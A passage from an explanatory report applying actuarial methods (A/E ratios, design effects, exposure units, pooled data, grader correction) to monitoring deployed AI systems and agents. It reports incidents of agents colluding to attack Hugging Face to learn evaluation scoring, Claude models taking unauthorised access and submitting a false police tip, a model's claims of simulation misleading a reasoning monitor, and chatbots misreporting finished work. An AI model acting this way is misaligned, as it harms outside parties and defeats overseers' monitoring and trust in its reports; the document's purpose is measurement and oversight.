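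The gradual rollouts should help most, because they leave some users on the old version for comparison. But Anthropic's list of changes doesn't include a regular count of failures in live sessions. Without one, Anthropic will still depend on users to report faults that its tests don't cover.

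## Rare and linked events among AI agents

AI agents use tools that can affect other people's computers. Some of their faults, such as Claude Code's forgetfulness, are common enough to count. Serious harm to outsiders is much rarer, and many agents may cause it together. An A/E ratio with a Poisson interval works poorly for such harm because it needs a reasonable number of events and assumes they are independent. Two incidents in July 2026, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, show how these conditions fail.

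### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI began a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

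The agents influenced one another. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on their message board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues also traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent.

An analyst who ignored this influence would overstate the precision of the estimate. Dividing 700 by 1,200 shows that 58% of agents joined, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 61%, but if another such group formed next month, almost all of its members might join an attack, or almost none.

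### Why 1,200 agents are not 1,200 trials

Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, the factor by which correlation increases the variance of a total:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of agents in the group and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them. The formula follows from scoring each agent 1 if it joins the attack, which has probability p, and 0 if it doesn't. Each agent adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the total score, and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of agents adds ρp(1 − p). The variance is therefore mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], where mp(1 − p) is the variance for independent agents.

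Dividing m by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would carry the same information. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect for 1,200 agents is 1 + 1,199 × 0.5 = 600.5, so the group provides about as much information as two independent trials.

| Assumed ρ | Independent trials equal to 1,200 agents | Independent trials equal to 12,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 12,000 |
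| 0.01 | 92 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a correlation (ρ) of 0.01 between agents removes more than nine-tenths of the information from 1,200 agents. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent trials can't exceed 1/ρ. The value of 0.5 is only an assumption. Estimating ρ would require several separate groups, but the Hugging Face attack provides only one.

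Agents that never communicate can still have correlated outcomes, because copies of one model have the same weights and therefore the same faults. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The incidents comprised seven runs, and one incident accounted for four of them, all with Claude Opus 4.7 and all attacking the same target. All seven runs took place in evaluations that one outside partner had built and that had internet access by mistake. An analyst could count one event per run, per incident or per supplier, for a total of seven, four or one.

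When Anthropic tried to recreate one of these situations, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, which suggests that 0.5 is not an extreme value for ρ. Suppose that 1% of evaluation tasks contain a similar fault, and that the model misbehaves in 80% of runs on those tasks and never on the others. The overall rate is 0.8%, and the correlation between two runs of the same task is also about 0.8. A hundred runs of one task then give only about as much information about the overall rate as 1.25 independent runs. Testing a hundred different tasks once each would give a much better estimate.

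Copies of a model don't always act alike, though. In one of the four incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after concluding that the systems were real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in that transcript, it usually continued the attack.

A developer should report the frequency and size of linked events separately. Insurers likewise count a hurricane as one event, however many claims follow, and add up the claims to find its cost. Counted this way, the Hugging Face attack would be one incident involving about 700 agents.

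### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes a different set of incidents, in which Claude models ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, reached restricted data and worked around limits on one of their own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the US. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the company attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task.

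On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model used a form there to submit an invented tip about an unsolved murder. 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The reporting lag was 72 days until detection and another nine or ten until notification. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

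The police could hardly have reported the problem, because their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. An experience study of July's incidents that closed at the end of August would have missed the incident. Delays can be even longer, as with one of the four cybersecurity incidents, which dated from January and which Anthropic found in August. Insurers use past delays to correct for late claims, but a developer with a handful of incidents has no stable pattern to use.

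The tip also shows how hard it is to define the event. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A grader that checked only for broken instructions might have passed the tip. "A false statement submitted to a real organisation" would be a better definition, because it doesn't depend on whether the developer had foreseen the action.

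### Tasks, hours, tool calls or permissions

OpenAI counted replies as exposure for a chatbot. An agent's work has no equally obvious unit, and the choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Suppose an old version of an agent has 10 incidents in 1,000 tasks that take an hour each, and the new version has 20 incidents in 1,000 tasks that take four hours each. At the old version's rate per task, 10 incidents were expected and the A/E ratio is 200%. At its rate per hour, 40 were expected and the ratio is 50%.

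| Exposure unit | When it is useful | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Comparing the risk of getting the same job done | A ten-minute task counts as much as a 34-hour one |
| Hour of running | Faults that can occur at any time | A faster agent does more in each hour |
| Tool call | Faults in single actions, such as deleting a file | One call may contain many actions, and most calls are harmless |
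| Time with a permission | Harm that requires a particular kind of access | The recorded permission may differ from the real one |

Tasks are a sensible unit for ordinary faults if they stay similar in length. For rare, serious harm, a developer should count the time during which an agent could have caused it, such as hours with live internet access or the ability to message outsiders. Waymo's school bus recall raised the same issue, since miles driven are a poor measure of how often a car meets a stopped bus.

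Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents shows how much an incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents, or 21 per million transcripts. It later found a fourth and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those but found no further incident of similar severity. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 0.008 per million, more than 2,500 times lower than the first rate. Most of the added transcripts probably gave Claude little or no opportunity to reach an outside system, so the lower rate doesn't mean the model was safer.

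A developer needs to test regularly what an agent can actually reach and use the result as the exposure. This is harder than reading permissions from a settings file, but the settings may not match the agent's actual access. All four evaluations were supposed to have no internet access, so their official exposure was zero hours. OpenAI had also intended its agents to be isolated.

### Incidents outside customer traffic

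The Hugging Face agents were taking part in an evaluation, and Anthropic's cases came from evaluations and internal use. Bot Mutiny reports that, to Anthropic's knowledge, none of the October cases involved customer data. Even a fully accurate experience study of customer traffic could therefore have missed all of these incidents. OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4, for example, left out the company's own employees and its coding agent.

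Evaluations and internal use need their own cells in the study, because the people whose systems an agent enters are harmed equally whether a customer or an employee started it. A developer could defend leaving evaluations out of the customer rate, since combining the two would exaggerate the risk to customers. In the cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had told its models to attack a target and had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have, and it considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The study should also begin before a model's release, since developers often give unreleased models difficult tasks and wide access.

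Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. Incidents on real websites should now become rarer in that cell because there is almost no exposure left. An A/E ratio based on hours of internet access would account for this, but one based on the number of evaluations would make the models look better behaved.

### How insurers plan for catastrophes

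Property insurers have long dealt with events that are both rare and linked. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 coastal houses worth $300,000 each, and each year there is a 2% chance of a storm that destroys a fifth of them. The storm would cost $600 million, so the expected cost is $12 million a year. Over five years, there is a 90% chance of no storm, which would give an A/E ratio of 0%. If one storm occurs, the ratio is 1,000%. The insurer can't learn much from either result about whether the 2% was right.

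Insurers therefore usually keep catastrophes out of the ordinary experience study and handle them in three other ways. They use scenario models, which simulate thousands of possible storms from weather records and physics and calculate the damage to insured houses. They set accumulation limits on how much they insure in one area. Covering only 3,000 houses on that coast would reduce the loss from the storm to $180 million. They also buy reinsurance, which might pay the part of the loss above $100 million.

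A scenario for AI agents would start with a shared fault, such as a bad update or an unintended connection between agents. The developer would estimate how many agents it could affect at once, what share would act on it and how much damage each would do. If 10,000 agents have the same access, half misuse it and each of those causes $2,000 of damage, the total is $10 million. The probability of such an event is much harder to estimate than a storm's, because hurricane modellers have more than a century of records, while developers have a few incidents involving models they have already replaced.

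Accumulation limits are more promising because they don't depend on knowing that probability. In the same scenario, limiting that access to 500 agents at a time would reduce the damage to $500,000, however likely the fault was. The limit should apply to agents that share a model, a permission or a means of communication. It fails if the separation between groups fails, as it did at OpenAI, so the developer has to test the separation too.

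Reinsurance is less useful because, although it can pay for repairs, it can't make stolen data private again. A reinsurer that covers many companies using the same model could also receive all their claims at once, so it would need its own accumulation limit.

### Near misses and samples of risky work

With so few serious incidents, a developer can learn more by also counting near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes two sources of near-miss data. One is a classifier that blocks an agent's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a human. The other is a review of recent internal evaluations, which found that models had used several faults in the test environments without compromising any outside system.

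Near misses give early warning and show which safeguards are doing most of the work. They can also yield an estimate of harm:

expected incidents = near misses × probability that a near miss becomes an incident

If 1,000 near misses occur in a year and each has a 1 in 500 chance of becoming an incident, the developer should expect two incidents. The developer can estimate that chance by rerunning the agent many times from the same point in a simulation, as Anthropic did with its research model. Insurers can't replay a near miss in this way. The estimate may still be wrong if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is in a simulation.

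A rising count of dangerous attempts may mean that agents are making more of them or that a better monitor is catching more. The monitor can also miss the worst cases. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the incident Anthropic considers the most worrying, which involved Mythos 5, though they caught the others it examined. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught these behaviours.

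Stratified sampling helps with a different problem, which is that risky work is a small part of all use. The developer divides tasks into groups by risk, grades a larger share of the risky ones, and weights the results by each group's true size. Suppose an agent performs a million tasks, of which 10,000 involve access to outside systems. The access leads to failures in 1% of those tasks. A random sample of 2,000 tasks would contain about 20 of the risky ones and would probably include no failures. Grading 1,000 from each group might give this result:

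| Tasks | Total | Graded | Failures found | Estimated failures | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With outside access | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 48–184 |
| All others | 990,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0–2,970 |

The estimate for the risky group is now useful. The upper limit for the other group comes from the rule of three and is far higher, because a sample of only a thousand tasks represents 990,000. Stratified sampling therefore works well only if the developer has put the dangerous tasks in the right group. For example, an agent whose internet access nobody knows about would be in the wrong group.

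An estimate of the overall incident rate depends as much on how often each set of conditions occurs in deployment as on the sample of test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute. That is 21%, with an interval of about 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. If such conditions applied to one task in 10,000, they would add about 21 incidents per million tasks to the overall rate.

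Neither method can estimate the rate of a kind of failure that has never occurred and that nobody is looking for. In all seven runs behind Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, the agent worked alone. Exposure to the risk of coordination was therefore zero, and the runs provide no evidence about what 1,200 agents would do if they could communicate. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the incidents, and the company had never tested the combination of conditions that produced the incidents.

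After a new kind of failure, knowing its cause is more useful than estimating a rate from one event. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate such incidents, including which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months. The developer could use the findings to define a new event to count, choose the right exposure for it and design a scenario to test before the next release.

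## Who must report outcome data

OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo acted mostly voluntarily when they published, respectively, misbehaviour rates, intrusions by AI agents, and mileage, while state laws require large American life insurers to submit records of their policies and claims every year. Actuaries combine the insurers' records into the industry tables that supply expected rates.

### How insurers pool their records

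Insurers pooled data voluntarily long before regulators required it. The Society of Actuaries' committee on individual life insurance dates from 1949, according to LIMRA, and draws volunteers from insurers, reinsurers and consultancies. The Society of Actuaries Research Institute's *2019 Individual Life Insurance Mortality Experience Report* (2024) compares deaths from 2012 to 2019 with an industry table from 2015. Consultancies also run private pools, including one with 17 companies and about 1.1 million deaths, described in Meng (2026), *TOAMS 6 results reveal emerging mortality experience in U.S. individual life insurance*.

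The Society and LIMRA began running studies together in 2021, when regulators were moving towards compulsory collection because some industry studies used outdated data. Purushotham reports that over 30 insurers have committed their data, which for many studies covers nearly 80% of policies in force. The partners hoped good voluntary studies would minimise the need for further compulsory ones.

The compulsory reporting system comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators write common rules. Its Valuation Manual sets out what companies must report, and state laws make the manual binding. For example, Vermont's statute *Experience reporting for policies in force* (2015) requires companies to submit any data on deaths, illness, customer behaviour or expenses that the manual prescribes.

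The NAIC has collected data on life insurance deaths since 2020. Eom, Allison and McNabb's draft rules, in *NAIC Collection of Group Annuity Mortality Experience*, aim to cover about 85% of the industry's mortality experience and exempt companies with less than $50 million in individual life premiums. An NAIC task force voted in April 2026 to add group annuities from January 2027, according to the NAIC's *Life Amendments to the 2027 Valuation Manual* (2026).

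The collection works as follows:

1. Each company submits its records for the previous calendar year, with control totals for policies, claims and amounts.
2. The NAIC checks the records for missing or impossible entries. The company reconciles them with its financial accounts and explains any differences.
3. The NAIC looks for odd patterns, such as claims with no matching policy, claim rates outside the range that chance would explain, or a sudden change in the mix of business.
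4. It calculates an A/E ratio for each company. An accredited actuary reviews the ratios, and a company whose ratio looks unreasonable must correct its data.
5. The NAIC combines the accepted records, and the Society of Actuaries or another professional body can turn them into tables.

Companies still own their records, which the law treats as confidential. Regulators can see an individual company's results, but the public sees only totals that combine enough companies to hide each one's identity. Outside auditors test the NAIC's data security at least once a year.

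All this checking is slow. *2026 Mortality Data Collection Kick-off* (McNabb, 2026) reported in June that NAIC staff were still helping companies complete their data for 2024.

### Why a small company needs the pool

Suppose a chain of clinics uses a chatbot for 20,000 conversations a year, and one in 5,000 contains a serious medical error. The chain would expect four errors a year. If it finds four, the 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 0.5 to 5.1 per 10,000 conversations, a tenfold range. Pooling data from a hundred similar chains, with 400 errors in total, would narrow the interval to about 1.8 to 2.2.

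The next year the chain finds 12 errors. If it has only its own record, it must compare 12 with four, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time. Measured against the pool's rate, the A/E ratio is 300%, with an interval of roughly 155% to 520%. If the pooled rate still applied, 12 or more errors would occur in only about one year in 1,000. The chain can therefore detect the problem a year or more sooner by using the pooled rate.

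The pool must consist of similar users, since a chain with sicker patients may have more errors for that reason alone. If all hundred chains use the same model, a faulty update can triple everyone's errors in the same week, a problem life insurers rarely face. A chain that compared itself with the others that week would find an A/E ratio near 100%. The expected rate should therefore come from a period before the update.

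### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit and policing, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't automatically count as high-risk.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's life. Article 73 also requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner after a death.

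The original text, European Union (2024), required the European Commission to adopt a template for monitoring plans and a list of what they must contain by February 2026. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to give providers more flexibility. But two providers of similar hiring software may then count different events in different units, which would prevent anyone from pooling their results.

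The same amendment postponed the main high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter and still formally apply from 2 August 2026. But they will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, because the postponed part contains both the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is meant to check.

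Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. According to the law firm Cooley, obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026. Under the 2026 amendment, the Office also receives incident reports about most high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. One body will therefore receive incident reports from several large developers, as the NAIC receives records of deaths from many insurers.

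The European Commission's draft *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has separate fields for the dates when an incident happened, when someone detected it and when the company realised it had to report it. Regulators could use these dates to measure reporting lag. When Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, 72 days passed before anyone detected it.

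### California, New York and medical devices

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The Act defines these incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so developers would not normally have to report that a model fabricated facts twice as often as its predecessor, however many people it misled.

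New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on reports of individual incidents, with a deadline of 72 hours.

US medical-device law has required reports for much longer. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that their device may have caused, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. They have five working days if urgent action is needed. These rules cover an AI tool only if the FDA regulates it as a device. The agency warns that these reports alone aren't enough to calculate how often a problem occurs, because many problems go unreported and the reports don't show how much people use each device. The FDA can order surveillance studies for some higher-risk devices, which could supply the missing data on use.

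The table compares these duties with the NAIC's. "No" means that the rule doesn't demand the item, although a company may supply it anyway.

| Rule | Event counts | Exposure | Expected rate fixed in advance | Trigger for action | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US life insurance (NAIC) | Yes, all deaths in the business covered | Yes | Yes, an industry table | Unreasonable ratios lead to data corrections | Yes, NAIC checks and an actuary's review |
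| EU monitoring, Article 72 | Performance data, with measures left to the provider | Not specified | No | No set rate | Authorities can examine the plan |
| EU incidents, Article 73 | Serious incidents only | No | No | Each incident leads to a report and investigation | Authorities can follow up |
| EU general-purpose models, Article 55 | Serious incidents only | No | No | Each incident leads to a report | AI Office can follow up |
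| California | Critical incidents only | No | No | Each incident leads to a report | No compulsory audit |
| New York | Critical incidents only | No | No | Each incident leads to a report | No compulsory audit |
| US medical devices | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Not in ordinary reports | No | Each event leads to a report | FDA can inspect or order a study |

None of the AI or device rules requires enough data to calculate an A/E ratio. Suppose two developers each report five serious incidents in a year, but one's agents performed 10 million tasks and the other's 100 million. The first has ten times the incident rate, but the regulator can't tell that from the number of reports. The federal crash reports for driverless cars have the same gap because they omit mileage.

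Incident reports and user complaints are still valuable for finding new kinds of failure, but they are weak evidence of whether a known failure has become more common.

### What practitioners told NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that publishes voluntary technical guidance, asked practitioners what makes deployed AI hard to monitor. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers. About 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies took part. The researchers sorted the comments into six kinds of monitoring.

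| Kind of monitoring | Question | One difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable labels and no settled baselines |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is it transparent and of high quality for users? | Little research on how people and AI systems affect each other |
| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
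| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | The rules are complex |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people flourish? | No agreed measures of benefit |

Information sharing was a recurring complaint. Developers often don't know what their business customers do with a model unless those customers tell them. Existing incident databases each use their own criteria, and workshop participants said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Counts from these databases therefore make a poor numerator, since they may include most occurrences of a newsworthy failure but only a small share of a dull one's.

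Participants also asked how to tell when a model was out of date, and how to monitor drift when staff act quickly on the results. Hospitals face the second problem with sepsis alerts. Correct labels are often late, expensive or unavailable, so a developer may see that users' questions have changed without knowing whether the answers have become worse.

The most basic gap was in methods. One participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others wanted performance baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction. Insurers have had such baselines for generations in their industry tables.

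The researchers collected views and did not survey companies, so their work can't show how many developers lack a baseline. People who attend a workshop on monitoring are also likely to take monitoring more seriously than most, so the gaps they described may be wider elsewhere.

### Claims against AI insurers

Insurers that cover AI failures have a commercial reason to pool loss data even if no law requires it, because they need to estimate claims to set premiums. It is unclear how much of this data they hold. Swiss Re's study of Waymo gives some idea of the imbalance between human and AI records. It compared 11 claims for the driverless cars with a human baseline of more than 500,000.

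Existing claims that involve AI would also be hard to find. A client who is harmed by a lawyer's invented citation may bring a professional liability claim, while a company that an AI agent broke into may claim on its cyber policy. Unless insurers add a common code for AI involvement, neither claim will enter a pool of AI losses. Insurers would need to record how much each customer used the system, since a premium alone is a poor measure of exposure.

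Even a complete pool of claims would miss harm for which nobody seeks compensation, such as the harm from most bad advice. Claims data is most promising for costly, visible failures, where the insurer has to establish the loss before it pays.

### Should pooling be compulsory?

The first argument for compulsory pooling is that it would make companies' results comparable. OpenAI bases its forecasts on its own definitions, graders and selection of traffic, so another company's lower rate for "fabricated facts" might mean only that its grader was more lenient. A common reporting plan would set the definition and the unit of exposure before anyone submitted data. Small businesses would benefit most because they have too few events to build their own baselines.

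Pooling would also allow independent checks. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that outside researchers can usually only send a system inputs and examine its outputs, while internal teams can see everything. Public chat collections fill some of the gap but can't show how often a failure occurs in current private use. A body that held the companies' records could recalculate their results. If such a body had held GE's long-term care claims, it could have rerun the 2016 reserve test with the claims data that managers left out.

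Voluntary data pools may be enough where companies need the results, as life insurers do. AI developers can sell a model without knowing their competitors' failure rates, and those with the worst records have the most reason not to join. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that companies lack incentives to report incidents and that some benefit from withholding information.

Privacy is a serious objection, because people tell chatbots about their health, relationships and crimes. A pool could reduce the risk by collecting only counts for each cell and merging cells with very few users. But nobody can check a count without seeing some of the conversations behind it. As a compromise, inspectors could grade a random sample on the developer's premises and take away only the totals. Strangers would still read people's conversations, so the sample should exclude identifying details and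 be no larger than the check requires.

Developers could also object that usage figures are trade secrets. Life insurers compete too, so the NAIC publishes only combined data. This works less well in a market with a handful of leading developers. If only two contribute to a published total, each can subtract its own figures to find the other's, and if four contribute, each can find the combined figures of the other three. Regulators could keep the results confidential, but customers could not then compare developers, which was one of the main reasons for pooling. Pooling by business customer would hide individual developers better but make it harder to trace a fault to one model.

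Cost is a weaker objection for large developers, because the sample size they need depends on how common a failure is and hardly at all on total traffic. If a behaviour occurs 20 times per 100,000 replies, a random sample of 500,000 will contain about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%, whether the service sends a million replies a day or 100 million. Small companies could be exempt, as small life insurers are, or could rely on their model supplier's logs.

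The hardest problem is agreeing on definitions. Vadlamani and colleagues cite COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased because its false alarm rate differed by race. The tool's developer replied that its risk scores were equally well calibrated across groups. Both could use the same data to support their case because they defined fairness differently.

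Even if companies share a definition, their reported rates aren't comparable when their graders differ in accuracy. Suppose two chatbots each produce 20 hateful replies per 100,000. One developer's grader catches 90% of them and the other's catches 50%, so the reported rates are 18 and 10. The second chatbot's rate looks 44% lower even though the true rates are the same. Every developer's grader would need to label the same hidden set of examples before anyone compared the reported rates. The examples would have to change regularly, or developers could tune their graders to them.

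A pool that worked at the NAIC's speed would also be of little use for AI. The NAIC's rules call for each reporting plan to be reviewed at least once every five years, and data for a given year can take more than 18 months to complete. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 within about seven months, so annual tables would mostly describe models that people no longer use.

These objections count against a compulsory pool of data on everything AI systems do. They are less persuasive against quarterly reports from the largest developers that cover a few well-defined behaviours and include usage counts, with an outside body entitled to inspect a sample. Adding usage counts to existing incident reports would be even easier, since developers already have those figures in their logs.

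## A monitoring plan for one chatbot behaviour, with numbers

A quarterly report to a regulator would come too late to catch a bad update, so a developer also needs a weekly monitoring plan. The example plan here is for a chatbot that sometimes tells users it has finished a task when it hasn't. Every rate, count and limit in the plan is illustrative unless attributed to a named study.

Williams and colleagues tracked this behaviour at OpenAI as "misrepresenting work completion" and counted 259 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. The forecast was 281, so the A/E ratio was 92%. The plan assumes a narrower definition and a much lower rate of 10 per 100,000, because the statistics are harder for rare behaviours and the most serious failures ought to be rare.

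### What to count

An event is a reply that tells the user a requested task is done when the conversation or the record of tool calls shows that it isn't. For example, a reply that says all the tests pass is an event if the model never ran them. If the model ran them but misread one result, that is a different fault and needs its own count. If the model repeats a false claim over five replies, only the first counts, since the repeats aren't independent.

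The unit of exposure is one assistant turn rather than one reply that claims a task is done. If a new version made twice as many such claims, true and false alike, users would meet twice as many false ones, but the false share of those claims would stay the same.

Each week the developer draws 200,000 turns at random from one version of the model and divides them into cells.

| Type of task | Turns in the sample | Expected rate per 100,000 | Expected events |
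|---|---|---|---|
| Coding with tools | 40,000 | 25 | 10.0 |
| Editing files and documents | 30,000 | 15 | 4.5 |
| Search and research | 30,000 | 10 | 3.0 |
| All other conversation | 100,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All | 200,000 | 10 | 20.0 |

The developer writes down these expected rates before release. It also sets a limit of 20 per 100,000, or 40 events a week, and will withdraw the version if the rate exceeds that limit, whatever the forecast.

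### Correcting for the grader

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real events it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of sound replies it wrongly flags. Together they determine what the developer sees:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Even a false-positive rate of 0.01% would double the count. Almost all of the 200,000 replies are sound, so it would add about 20 false events to the 20 real ones. The same error rate distorts the count less when the behaviour is more common. At the rate OpenAI measured, the sample would contain about 518 cases, and 20 false ones would add only 4%.

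If the grader also misses a fifth of the real events, it flags 16 of them plus 20 false positives, or 36 in total. If the true rate doubles, it flags 32 real events and still 20 false positives, or 52 in total, so the flagged count rises by only 44%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing the formula, a correction that dates from 1978:

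true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, (0.018% − 0.01%) ÷ (80% − 0.01%) gives the correct 0.01%.

To estimate the two error rates, people label a sample of replies that the grader has also labelled. The share of real events that it flagged estimates the sensitivity, and the share of sound replies that it flagged estimates the false-positive rate. Lee and colleagues also give the variance of the corrected rate. Writing p for the observed rate, θ for the true rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate, it is

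variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] ÷ (s − f)²

where n is the number of machine-graded replies, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound replies and real events that people have checked. With 10,000 sound replies and 200 real events checked, the middle term is about 11 times as large as the first. The standard error of the corrected rate is then 13 per 100,000, which is more than the rate itself. Grading more replies by machine would shrink only the first term. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about a similar formula.

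Checking enough sound replies takes a great deal of time. If people checked 10,000 and found no false positives, then by the rule of three the false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 60 false events a week. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires about 100 false positives, which means checking about a million replies. At a minute each, that would take almost 17,000 hours.

A more flexible method has the same problem. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, adjust the average machine label by the average difference between human and machine labels on replies that have both. The result is unbiased however poor the machine grader is. But if people check 5,000 random replies a week, a single disagreement moves the weekly estimate by 40 events (200,000 ÷ 5,000), twice the expected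 number.

Having people read every flagged reply is much less work. With 36 a week, it takes a few hours and removes the false positives directly, leaving 16 confirmed events. The developer then needs to estimate only the sensitivity, and can do so by running a second, less strict grader that flags perhaps 2,000 replies a week and having people read those too. If over ten weeks they find 160 events that the main grader caught and 40 that it missed, its sensitivity is about 80%, with an interval of 74% to 85%. The true sensitivity may be lower, because this estimate leaves out events that both graders miss.

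The developer has to repeat this check for every release, because a grader's accuracy depends on the model it is grading. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the gap between a grader's sensitivity and its false-positive rate, which is zero for a grader that guesses. When one model graded answers to biology questions, the gap was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. In one of Fiedler's tests, using one calibration for two models reversed the verdict on which was better.

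At a sensitivity of 80%, grading 250,000 turns a week instead of 200,000 would bring the expected number of confirmed events back to 20. To keep the arithmetic simple, we will assume that number from here on.

### False alarms from repeated testing

If the forecast is right and events are independent, 30 or more events occur by chance in about 2.2% of weeks. A trigger of 30 would be reasonable for a single test, but a developer that tracks 20 such behaviours for 52 weeks runs 1,040 tests and should expect about 23 false alarms. Staff who investigate a false alarm about every two weeks will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

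More frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated the common practice of repeating a test at the 5% level after every new observation. The repeated test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

The simplest remedy is a higher weekly limit. A count of 36 or more occurs by chance in only 0.08% of weeks, which means less than one false alarm a year across all 20 behaviours. But a higher limit also takes longer to detect a real increase. If the true rate rises by half, to 30 events a week, the count reaches 36 in about 16% of weeks, so the average wait for an alarm is more than six weeks.

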